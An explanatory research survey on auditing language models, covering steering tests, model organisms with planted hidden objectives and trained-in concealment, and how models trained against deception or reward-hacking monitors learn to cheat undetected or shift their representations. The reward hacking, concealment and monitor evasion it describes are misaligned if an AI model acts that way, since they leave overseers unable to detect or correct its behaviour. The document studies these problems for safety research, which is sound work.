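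*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes steering vectors that worked without recreating the model's natural state. One made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural change in the activation. Vectors of a natural size had little effect. Copying in the natural activation at the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it in at that layer and all the remaining ones.

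A stricter test checks whether later steps use the altered value correctly. Suppose a model has a running total of 7, and a researcher changes its internal record to 9. If the next instruction is to add 5, the answer should be 14, and if it is to double the total, 18. A vector that merely made "14" more likely would fail the second case.

Shih and colleagues ran a test like this on a model they had trained to track a hidden value through a series of moves. After they changed the value, the model's next step followed the new value in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random changes. To test the language-switching explanation similarly, a researcher could strengthen the model's representation of the user as Russian, then ask the model where the user probably grew up. A change in that answer would be better evidence for the explanation than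 another reply in Russian.

### What a failed steering test refutes

A failed steering experiment shows only that one change, at one place and strength, didn't have the expected effect on the inputs tested. The concept may still be present, and the model may still use it.

The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered a small Qwen model from English into Chinese. Steering at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal size. But the same kind of steering worked poorly in the early layers and at layer 12. Someone who had tried only layer 12 might have concluded that the direction didn't matter.

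The rhyme experiment may have had the same problem. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

The steering vector may also represent the behaviour poorly. Braun finds that steering is less reliable when examples with and without a behaviour overlap along the steering direction, and suggests that a single direction is sometimes too simple to capture the behaviour.

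A test that removes part of a model can miss that part's role if the model has a backup. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, removing one doesn't change the answer, even though both matter. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later parts of a model can also adjust to make up for a missing component. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026) favors adding a feature's direction over removing the feature, although adding it can push the model into an unnatural state.

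Sometimes, though, a failed test is a good reason to doubt a feature, because a feature can be good evidence of what is in a model's input and still have little influence on its output. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents looked for SAE features that represented Portuguese. Many of the features they chose clearly separated Portuguese text from other text, but only a small fraction reliably made the model write about or in Portuguese.

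A failed test is more informative if the researcher first shows that the method can work. Suppose steering at a certain layer reliably changes a model's planned rhymes, but a vector for a suspected plan to deceive has no effect there at any strength that leaves the text fluent. That would count against the claim that this vector controls the plan at that layer. To argue that the model has no such plan, the researcher would also have to try other layers, look for backup mechanisms and test vectors found in other ways.

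## Measuring a search method on planted faults

To measure how many faults a search misses, someone has to run it on a system whose faults are already known, because confirming one finding doesn't show how many others the search missed. Software testers build such systems by putting old bugs back into programs, and AI safety researchers train model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw.

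### Putting old bugs back into programs

Counting crashes is the simplest way to compare two fuzzers, but it can favour the wrong one. Suppose one fuzzer produces 900 crashing inputs, all from a single bug, while another produces three, each from a different bug. A crash count ranks the first fuzzer higher even though it found fewer bugs. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) argue in *Magma* that grouping the crashes by apparent cause first doesn't fix this, because the usual grouping rules often misidentify the cause. They also cite a review of 32 fuzzing papers, none of which gave enough detail to support its claim of an improvement.

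Their alternative, Magma, is a set of seven widely used programs with about 2 million lines of code and 118 known bugs. These are real bugs that developers had already fixed, and Hazimeh and colleagues put each one back by hand.

1. They found a bug report and the change to the code that had fixed the bug.
2. They undid that change in the latest version of the program.
3. They worked out the exact condition under which the bug causes a fault.
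4. Just before the faulty code, they inserted a check, which they call a canary, to record whether a run got that far and whether the condition was true.

Suppose a program divides *c* by *a* × *b* without checking for zero. A fuzzer *reaches* this bug whenever the program gets to that line, but *triggers* it only if *a* or *b* is zero. It *detects* the bug if it also notices the fault, for instance because the program crashes. Counting bugs reached, triggered and detected separately helps show where a fuzzer is weak. A fuzzer that reaches many bugs but triggers few needs better inputs, and one that triggers bugs without detecting them needs a better oracle.

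A canary can also help the fuzzer find the fault. If the canary were an ordinary branch, a fuzzer guided by coverage would detect new coverage when *a* was zero and keep that input. Hazimeh and colleagues therefore wrote the canaries as calculations without branches, which run the same code every time. They tested seven fuzzers for 200,000 CPU-hours.

Testers who know the total number of bugs can tell how many a fuzzer missed. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on an updated set of 127 bugs. Together, the fuzzers reached 77 bugs and triggered 43, so about two-thirds of the known bugs never caused a fault. AFL++, a successor to AFL, triggered 40, while libFuzzer triggered 10.

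### A hidden objective and four teams

The best-known counterpart for language models is the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The target was the model whose answers revealed its goal about 0.7% of the time when researchers added noise to its activations.

Companies train chat models partly with reward models, which score answers in place of human raters. The target's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew users wouldn't want this. Training planted the objective in two stages, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of the target made from Claude Haiku 3.5.

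1. The model read a collection of text that included invented documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, on the biases of reward models. The paper listed 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

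That left five biases the model had only read about. If it acts on those too, it has probably learned the general objective in addition to 47 separate habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to trick the model into revealing its objective, and reading SAE features. Access to the training data seems to have been crucial. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a later study in which AI agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The successful SAE may have worked partly as a complicated way to search for those documents.

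A company auditing its own model can search the training data, but that data might not contain a document describing a dangerous objective that arose by accident. The game also used only one model, and human teams can't play again once they know the answer.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single target with 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

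Sheshadri and colleagues used two kinds of training data to plant each behaviour. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. The weaker version had a model imitate replies that revealed nothing, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. Combining the two kinds of data with the two kinds of training against confession gave four models for each behaviour.

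The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge model marked any of the ten as correct, which is a lenient standard. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each tool.

Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the target model. Text completion has the target continue a text without chat formatting. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. Each tool also has an assisted version, in which another model writes many varied prompts and returns the results together.

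| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that read or change activations did worse than the assisted prompting tools. They were honesty steering, a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens (which translates activations into likely next words), and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). On models trained on documents and given the weaker confession training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger confession training, they lowered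 the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

SAEs helped in at least one case. Using only chat, the agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. When it had SAE features about AI governance to follow up, it succeeded in 8. But on the same model, it succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with assisted prefilling.

How the behaviours were planted mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger confession training, and no tool raised the success rate on it by more than 2.1 points.

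The results for assisted text completion show how the choice of test models can make a tool look better than it is. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, but it must have averaged only about 31% on the other two groups for the overall rate to be 58.0%. Models trained on documents about their own behaviour tend to produce similar documents when they continue plain text. If the test had included only these models, the problem of finding hidden behaviours would have looked nearly solved.

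A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the agent. One model had a hidden habit of writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent still tried generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering often produced admissions of misconduct the models hadn't been trained for, which sent the agent after false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between a tool's evidence and an agent's success the tool-to-agent gap. It resembles Magma's gap between triggering a bug and detecting it, but a better investigator might close the tool-to-agent gap without any change to the tool. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so some of these tools may be more useful than the table suggests.

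### Auditing with a natural language autoencoder

AuditBench didn't include NLAs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on the model with the reward-model objective. They based the auditor agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game. The auditor won if its report went beyond listing the target's odd habits and showed that the target had learned that these habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

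They trained both the NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include the invented documents. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. The agent then read NLA descriptions of the activations in the response and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias.

Anthropic reports that agents without training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help, whether or not the agents had training data. The SAEs found features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

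If runs are independent, an auditor with a 12% success rate needs 24 runs for a 95% chance of at least one correct report, because 1 − 0.88²⁴ is about 0.95. An auditor with a 3% success rate would need 99. The higher rate requires far fewer runs, but about 21 of the 24 reports would still miss the root cause, and a real auditor would have no answer key to tell which were right.

The researchers also trained the NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model, where they knew from earlier work that there was a feature for reward-model bias. A real auditor wouldn't know this. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through produced text that mentioned specific biases but never reward models in this way, so an auditor of an unfamiliar model who chose the later layer might miss the objective. The researchers' prior knowledge is a little like a canary that reveals the location of a bug, though an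 auditor could make up for not having it by trying several layers, which would mean training an NLA at each.

Searching the training data was often more effective than reading activations. Agents that could search only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. NLAs gave these agents no benefit. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the problem had started there and mostly searched that data instead of the early text. NLAs did help these agents find the root cause.

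Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA's performance on all their tests improved early in training, but that extended training could make it worse on some of the auditing tests.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to read

All these targets are narrow fine-tunes, finished models that researchers trained further on data about one behaviour. Minder and colleagues had already found that such training leaves clear traces in the activations. If a behaviour that arose in ordinary training leaves weaker traces, success on model organisms would make a search method look better than it is.

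Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same behaviours in different ways. They trained 61 model organisms, with about a billion parameters each, using seven methods and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk might be easier to find in one model only because that model showed it more.

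The most realistic method changed the data in one stage of a model's original training, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. This stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Organisms made this way were nearly always among the hardest to read with activation oracles or steering.

Another method made the quirks even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues had each organism answer questions, then trained a student model of a different type on its answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but only 16.3% of the time in the students. When the original organism had learned its quirk through DPO, they identified it in the student only 5.6% of the time. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning uses text in an unnatural style that leaves its own traces, whereas the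 student learns the quirk only from text in a model's normal style.

These results suggest that the usual model organisms can be unrealistically easy to read, but they don't show how hard natural behaviours are to read. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which should also make the data more natural, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the quirk, the reading tool and the type of model. A single high score is therefore little evidence of a tool's quality, which is why Szablewski and colleagues compare choosing an organism to a lottery.

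Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. Two of the cake-baking organisms showed their quirk 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure an organism's general knowledge, the quality of its conversation, and how closely its reasoning and activations resemble those of the original model.

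Among 19 organisms from the earlier study, the logit lens worked better on the less damaged ones, and its performance correlated with their general knowledge at 0.76. Some crude organisms may therefore be harder to read than realistic ones, the opposite of the usual worry. In a new set of models with biases in medical reasoning, the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. A related tool, the Jacobian lens, revealed less about the bias in gender-biased models that were better at conversation, but more in race-biased models with better medical accuracy. These results are all correlations, so the damage itself may not have caused the differences in how easy the models were to read.

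Wang and colleagues recommend using DPO and then moving the organism partway back towards the original model. If *W*₀ is the list of original weights and *W*₁ the list after training, the new weights are

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁.

With *q* = 0.8, a weight that training had moved from 2 to 3 would become 2.8. One organism recommended more aggressive treatment for younger patients. Lowering *q* as far as 0.8 left this bias about as strong as before, but by 0.6 it was too weak for the test. The model's medical accuracy improved as *q* fell, and its reasoning became more natural. Lowering *q* makes an organism more like a working model, but the bias still comes from training designed to plant it.

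### Exposing a behaviour by training part of the model

Another way to expose hidden behaviour is to see how readily a model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share of the adjustable weights change. They expect a model that already has the behaviour in hidden form to need fewer changes to show it openly.

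1. Collect a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Train the model on them for about 100 steps, changing only a fraction *p* of the adjustable weights.
3. Repeat the training with all those weights free to change.
4. Have a judge model score how strongly each version shows the behaviour on new prompts, and divide the first score by the second.
5. Compare this ratio with the ratio for a model, or a behaviour, that should have nothing hidden.

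If the scores are 32 with limited training and 50 with full training, the ratio is 0.64. The fraction *p* matters because a model learns nothing if it is too small, and any model can learn the behaviour if it is too large.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five organisms that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish these organisms from well-behaved controls. Each organism learned its own hidden behaviour faster than its control did when 5% of the weights were free to change. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples merely related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues had picked these seven because they showed their behaviours clearly, so the method might work less well on the rest.

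They also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Changing 15% to 25% of the adjustable weights was enough to bring this out almost fully in Gemma, but not in two models without the tendency. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights free to change, its ratio was 0.64 for these false claims, compared with 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

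This method has an advantage over searching activations because it produces a number that doesn't depend on interpreting internal states. But the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, so the search isn't open-ended. The method also doesn't reveal which prompts trigger the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

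### Transplanted bugs and planted behaviours

A bug in Magma is code that a programmer wrote by mistake. Putting it back restores the same kind of fault, and an input that triggers it proves that the transplant worked. Transplants sometimes fail. When Hazimeh and colleagues updated Magma in 2025, they had to repair or retire 57 of 138 older bugs because these no longer fitted the current code.

A planted behaviour offers no equivalent proof. Researchers can check that an organism behaves as intended, but two organisms with the same behaviour can differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. To show that an organism stores a behaviour the way a naturally trained model would, researchers would need to know how such a model stores it, which is part of what they want their tools to discover.

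Fuzzing researchers have also used artificial faults. An older test set called LAVA-M has 2,265 planted bugs, all of one simple type, triggered when the input contains a particular "magic" value. A fuzzer could do well on it by guessing magic values well. Hazimeh and colleagues built Magma partly because such bugs lack the complexity of real ones. Text completion's success on document-trained models raises a similar concern about AuditBench, but AuditBench included a variety of training methods, which made the problem visible.

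Planted behaviours are usually defended as the only cases with known answers. Without known answers, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell a clean model from a missed fault, and nobody can calculate a success rate. This is a good reason to use model organisms, but it doesn't show that success rates measured on them apply to natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that nobody knows which kind of organism best represents future models, and recommend testing tools on many kinds. A tool that works across several training methods deserves more trust than one with a single high score.

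The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool may fail to find a planted behaviour because the model organism is damaged. Such a failure is therefore not a reliable reason to rule the tool out, as it would be if planted behaviours were always easier to find than natural ones.

There are also more known answers than the defence implies. Gemma's distress, Qwen's false claims about running code and Claude's sudden switches into Russian all arose in ordinary training, and researchers found them by other means. A collection of models with such faults would be a closer counterpart to Magma than a collection of model organisms. It would favour faults that existing methods can find, as Magma does. Its controls would be less certain, because a behaviour that nobody has observed in a model may still be there. It would contain few or no cases of strategic deception, because researchers still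 struggle to establish that a model's false statement was a strategic lie.

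## How a trained model adapts to its detectors

When developers fix a bug that a fuzzer found, they usually keep the input that caused the crash as a regression test and rerun it after later changes in case the bug comes back. *Documentation Source Text* describes this practice for SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers have collected old test cases from AFL and two other fuzzing projects, and a tool called fuzzcheck reruns a few thousand of them whenever someone runs the standard tests. The program does not adapt to these tests on its own, so if it passes, it is because somebody corrected the code.

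Developers of neural networks can also save a prompt that raised an alarm and rerun it after a fix. But they usually fix a network by training it further, and training can change how the network represents a problem as well as whether the problem occurs. A probe that gave a worrying reading before the fix may give a reassuring one afterwards because the problem is gone or because the network now represents it differently.

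### Software that adapts through its authors

Software sometimes comes to resist its tests, but only because its developers change it. The testing expert Boris Beizer compared one form of this to insects becoming resistant to a pesticide. His "pesticide paradox" is that every testing method leaves behind subtler bugs that it can't find. If a fuzzer can find 90 of a program's 100 bugs and the developers fix all 90, running the fuzzer again will find nothing, although 10 bugs remain. The program has improved, and those 10 bugs are no harder to find than before.

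Some developers make their programs hard to fuzz, for example to slow down attackers looking for bugs. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that some of its diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Engineers had to design that software, but some language models can detect an evaluation, or noise in their own activations, without being programmed to.

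### What training rewards

Suppose developers want to stop a model from deceiving users, and they have a detector that gives each answer a deception score *d*. They can train the model to maximize *R* − λ*d*, where *R* is the task reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. The score falls if the model deceives people less, but it also falls if the deception continues and the detector no longer registers it. The formula rewards both changes equally. The model doesn't need to intend to fool the detector, because training reinforces whatever changes raise the reward.

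Which change happens depends partly on the task. Nanda (2026) points out in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that training generally takes the path of least resistance. If the model can do well on the task only by deceiving, the detector has to withstand a lot of pressure from training. If honest answers can score nearly as well, the detector only has to be harder to evade than honesty is to learn.

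### Filtering models or training them

Developers can avoid this pressure by using the detector only to accept or reject finished models. Suppose 10% of 1,000 candidate models are bad, and a detector misses 20% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

- Of the 100 bad models, 20 pass.
- Of the 900 good models, 855 pass.
- The share of bad models among those that pass is 20 / 875, or about 2.3%.

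Suppose the developers train all the candidates against the detector instead, and this raises its miss rate to 90% without making any of the bad models good. Then 90 bad models pass along with the same 855 good ones, so 90 of the 945 models that pass, or about 9.5%, are bad. The results look better because the detector now flags only 55 models, down from 125.

This comparison assumes that training fixes none of the bad models. If it also reduced the number of bad models from 100 to 24, the share of bad models among those that pass would be about the same as with filtering. The developers therefore need to know how much of the fall in the detector's scores comes from better behaviour, and they can't learn this from the same detector.

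*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives a more pessimistic example. It assumes that only 10% of models are aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intended, and that a test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the others. If the developers discard every model that fails and start again with a new training method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. MacDermott expects that training models to pass the test would leave the chance at about 10%, but calls this an intuition rather than a mathematical result.

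In an analogy from the same post, two people each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it does speak French. Bob puts the sentence on a poster beforehand, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money.

Filtering can be expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so developers would need five to six training runs on average to get one that passes, which may be unaffordable for a large model. Filtering also can't help much if nearly every training method fails. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

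Developers may also adjust their training methods until a model passes, instead of picking new methods at random. This would gradually fit the methods to the detector, and the model would adapt through its developers' changes, as software does. MacDermott accepts that this can happen but considers it much less of a problem in practice than training on the detector directly.

### Why random errors do less harm

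In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured how well detectors keep working when developers train a model against them. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They built three environments in which the model could earn a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, and ran each set-up ten times with the training data in different orders.

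| Environment | What the designers wanted | How the model could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Programs that pass a set of tests | Replacing the tests |
| Medical chat | Answers that agree with a physician's | Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Biographies | Detailed, accurate, well-written paragraphs | Adding details that aren't true |

In the coding environment, training penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was a probe, and the other was a much larger language model that judged the text. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. The trained models were also far worse at solving the problems than models trained without the loophole.

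Wong and colleagues then made artificial monitors for the same environment by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The versions with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat the real monitors, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training.

The rewards help explain why a monitor with random errors can work. A program that passed earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for compiling, and a flagged answer lost 3. When cheating started to spread, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the average rewards were as follows.

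- Cheating earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.
- An honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest attempts therefore had a higher expected reward, and because the monitor's errors were random, the model couldn't learn a way of cheating that the monitor would miss more often. A monitor with random errors still has to be accurate enough, though. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for an honest attempt. The two are equal at 82.5% accuracy.

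Now suppose cheating answers come in ten equally common kinds, and a real monitor always catches nine of them and always misses the tenth. Before training, it too catches 90% of cheating. But the tenth kind earns 3.5 points every time, while the other nine earn 0.5. Training therefore makes the tenth kind more common, until the monitor misses nearly all cheating. Fuzzers also have systematic blind spots, but a program's bugs don't become concentrated in those blind spots from one campaign to the next.

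A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will perform during training. Wong and colleagues found that four language models were about equally accurate as judges before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it. Models trained with the best of these judges solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with the judge used in most of the experiments.

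### When the reading changes but the behaviour doesn't

A monitor that reads text can lose accuracy only when the text changes, but a probe can also lose accuracy through representation drift, in which training changes how the model encodes a concept and a probe built earlier becomes less accurate. To measure drift, Wong and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same text and compared the probe's scores on their activations. In the runs with a probe penalty, cheating spread first and the drift followed. The penalty only lowered the reward for flagged answers and gave the model no direct information about how to change its activations.

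Drift also occurred when the model behaved well. One probe was trained on examples of cheating from the coding environment itself. In every run that repeated the data order of those examples, it prevented cheating and its scores didn't drift. In runs with a new data order, it still suppressed cheating, but its scores drifted about as much as the ordinary probe's. An auditor who saw only the good behaviour would have no reason to suspect that the probe had become unreliable.

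Discarding flagged answers, so that the model didn't learn from them at all, completely prevented the drift in the probe's readings that penalties caused. But the model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start, and when the monitor was a language model, discarding answers worked no better than penalising them. Larger penalties suppressed cheating more effectively but caused more drift. In the set-up with the heaviest penalties, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

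Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two environments. They used more sensitive monitors and easier problems, and also used a stronger judge or discarded flagged answers. In the medical chats, this reduced cheating by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of models trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the stronger judge removed nearly all the cheating, but the probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the false statements in its training data but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged later. These results all come from one small model, and the researchers knew exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

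### What a new probe can recover

If a probe stops working, researchers may be able to train a new one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models deliberately trained against their own internal representations. It distinguishes five levels of monitoring by how much of the original detector a researcher has to replace.

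| Level | What reads the concept after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at another layer |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output |

If only the fifth level works, the separate model may still catch bad behaviour, but researchers haven't shown that they can read the concept inside the trained model.

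In the main image experiment, a network had to tell land birds from waterbirds. All 2,066 training pictures showed land birds on land backgrounds and waterbirds on water, so the network could predict the labels equally well from the bird or the background. After ordinary training, it got only 51.6% right on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Fel and colleagues used the network's activations to provide the guidance toward the bird that the labels lacked.

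1. They showed the network 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, and averaged the difference in activations. This gave a direction *v* for the background.
2. They added a penalty for relying on that direction. In its simplest form, the penalty was λ · E[(∇*s*(*z*)·*v*)²], where *z* is the activation, *s* is the network's output, and ∇*s*(*z*)·*v* measures how much the output changes as the activation moves along *v*.
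3. They recalculated *v* every 100 steps, in case the network had started to represent the background differently.
4. They tested the network on both backgrounds and checked whether old and new probes could still detect the background.

Accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. With some forms, the original probe still detected the background almost perfectly, so the network represented the background without basing its answer on it. With the forms that gave the highest accuracy, the original probe and a new nonlinear probe both performed at chance. Fel and colleagues conclude that the network had stopped representing the background at that layer. A probe may therefore stop detecting a concept because the network no longer represents it there.

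In other cases the network still represented the concept. When Fel and colleagues kept *v* fixed, the network began to represent the background along a different direction. When they used a technique that removes a concept's linear trace from a middle layer, a new linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.59, little better than chance. A nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later. Someone who checked only the first two levels at that layer would have wrongly concluded that the background was gone.

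In language models, new linear probes usually recovered the concept. The experiments covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), looking at a forbidden file that contained the answer to a puzzle, and giving harmful answers.

| What the training discouraged | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reading a forbidden file, penalty through the reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
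| Reading a forbidden file, gradients through the probe | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, gradients through the probe | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The scores for the forbidden file are balanced accuracy, and the others are AUROC. "Gradients through the probe" means that the training algorithm directly calculates how to adjust the weights to lower the probe's score. This damaged the original probe far more than a lower reward did. Wong and colleagues found substantial drift even with a penalty on the reward, so avoiding gradients seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

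These results are encouraging for anyone monitoring a known concept, but training a new probe requires new labelled examples. Fel and colleagues could train one because they knew which pictures showed water and which answers were harmful, but an open-ended search looks for dangers that nobody has labelled. Fel and colleagues also say nobody yet knows whether the results will hold for the largest models and longest training runs.

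### Using a lie detector only to label data

Developers can also use a detector to prepare training data, without using it to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested this on models with up to 405 billion parameters.

1. They trained a probe on the original model's activations, using answers they knew to be truthful or deceptive.
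2. They took pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive, and had the probe flag any that looked deceptive.
3. They simulated two labellers. An expensive one, who could recognise lies, scored the flagged answers, and a cheap one, whom lies often fooled, scored the rest. A truthful answer got 1 point, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1.
4. They turned the scores into preferences. An answer with score *a* beat one with score *b* with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so an unflagged lie beat the truth about 73% of the time and a flagged lie only about 12%.
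5. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train the language model.

The language model never receives the probe's score, but the probe's mistakes still affect it through the labels. If the probe misses one kind of lie, the reward model may learn to give that kind higher rewards.

With the probe set to catch 99% of the lies in the data, undetected lies made up 34% of the trained model's answers for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. Part of this difference seems to come from larger models lying less even before reinforcement learning. Retraining the probe on the finished models left these rates about the same, so the original probe evidently still worked about as well as a new one. Hollinsworth and colleagues had also limited how far training could move each model from its starting point, which may have helped.

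The probe's false alarms were a bigger problem. Probes trained on the Qwen models' activations from one dataset and tested on another wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. Even so, penalising every flagged answer without paying an expert to check it reduced undetected lies about as well as the full procedure.

The simulation was easier than real labelling in some ways, because every pair contained one lie and one truthful answer, and a reader could recognise each lie from the conversation. The developers also needed labelled lies that resembled the ones they wanted to prevent, as they would when refitting a probe.

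### Whether to train on internal detectors

Researchers disagree about whether developers should use internal detectors in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) collects arguments on both sides. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in 2025, because developers need those tools to detect misbehaviour. The post also describes an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor looked for cheating in a model's written reasoning. After being trained against the monitor, the model still cheated but no longer made this obvious in its reasoning.

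A reply to Nanda's post adds that developers who train only on a model's answers can still check its written reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on the activations too and the warnings stop, they have nothing deeper to check.

Nanda responds that all training uses imperfect measures of good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to allow measures of outputs but forbid measures of internal states. Some goals may be easier to specify through internal states, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching. The bird experiment is a simple example, since a direction in the network's activations could specify which feature to use when the labels couldn't. Nanda also doubts that current lie detectors are good enough to be worth protecting.

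Much of the disagreement is about whether safeguards can protect a developer's ability to audit the model. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests training with one set of interpretability tools, which would have to use little compute, and testing with another, which could be slower and more thorough. Goodfire, where Fel and colleagues did their work, has a commercial interest in training models with interpretability tools.

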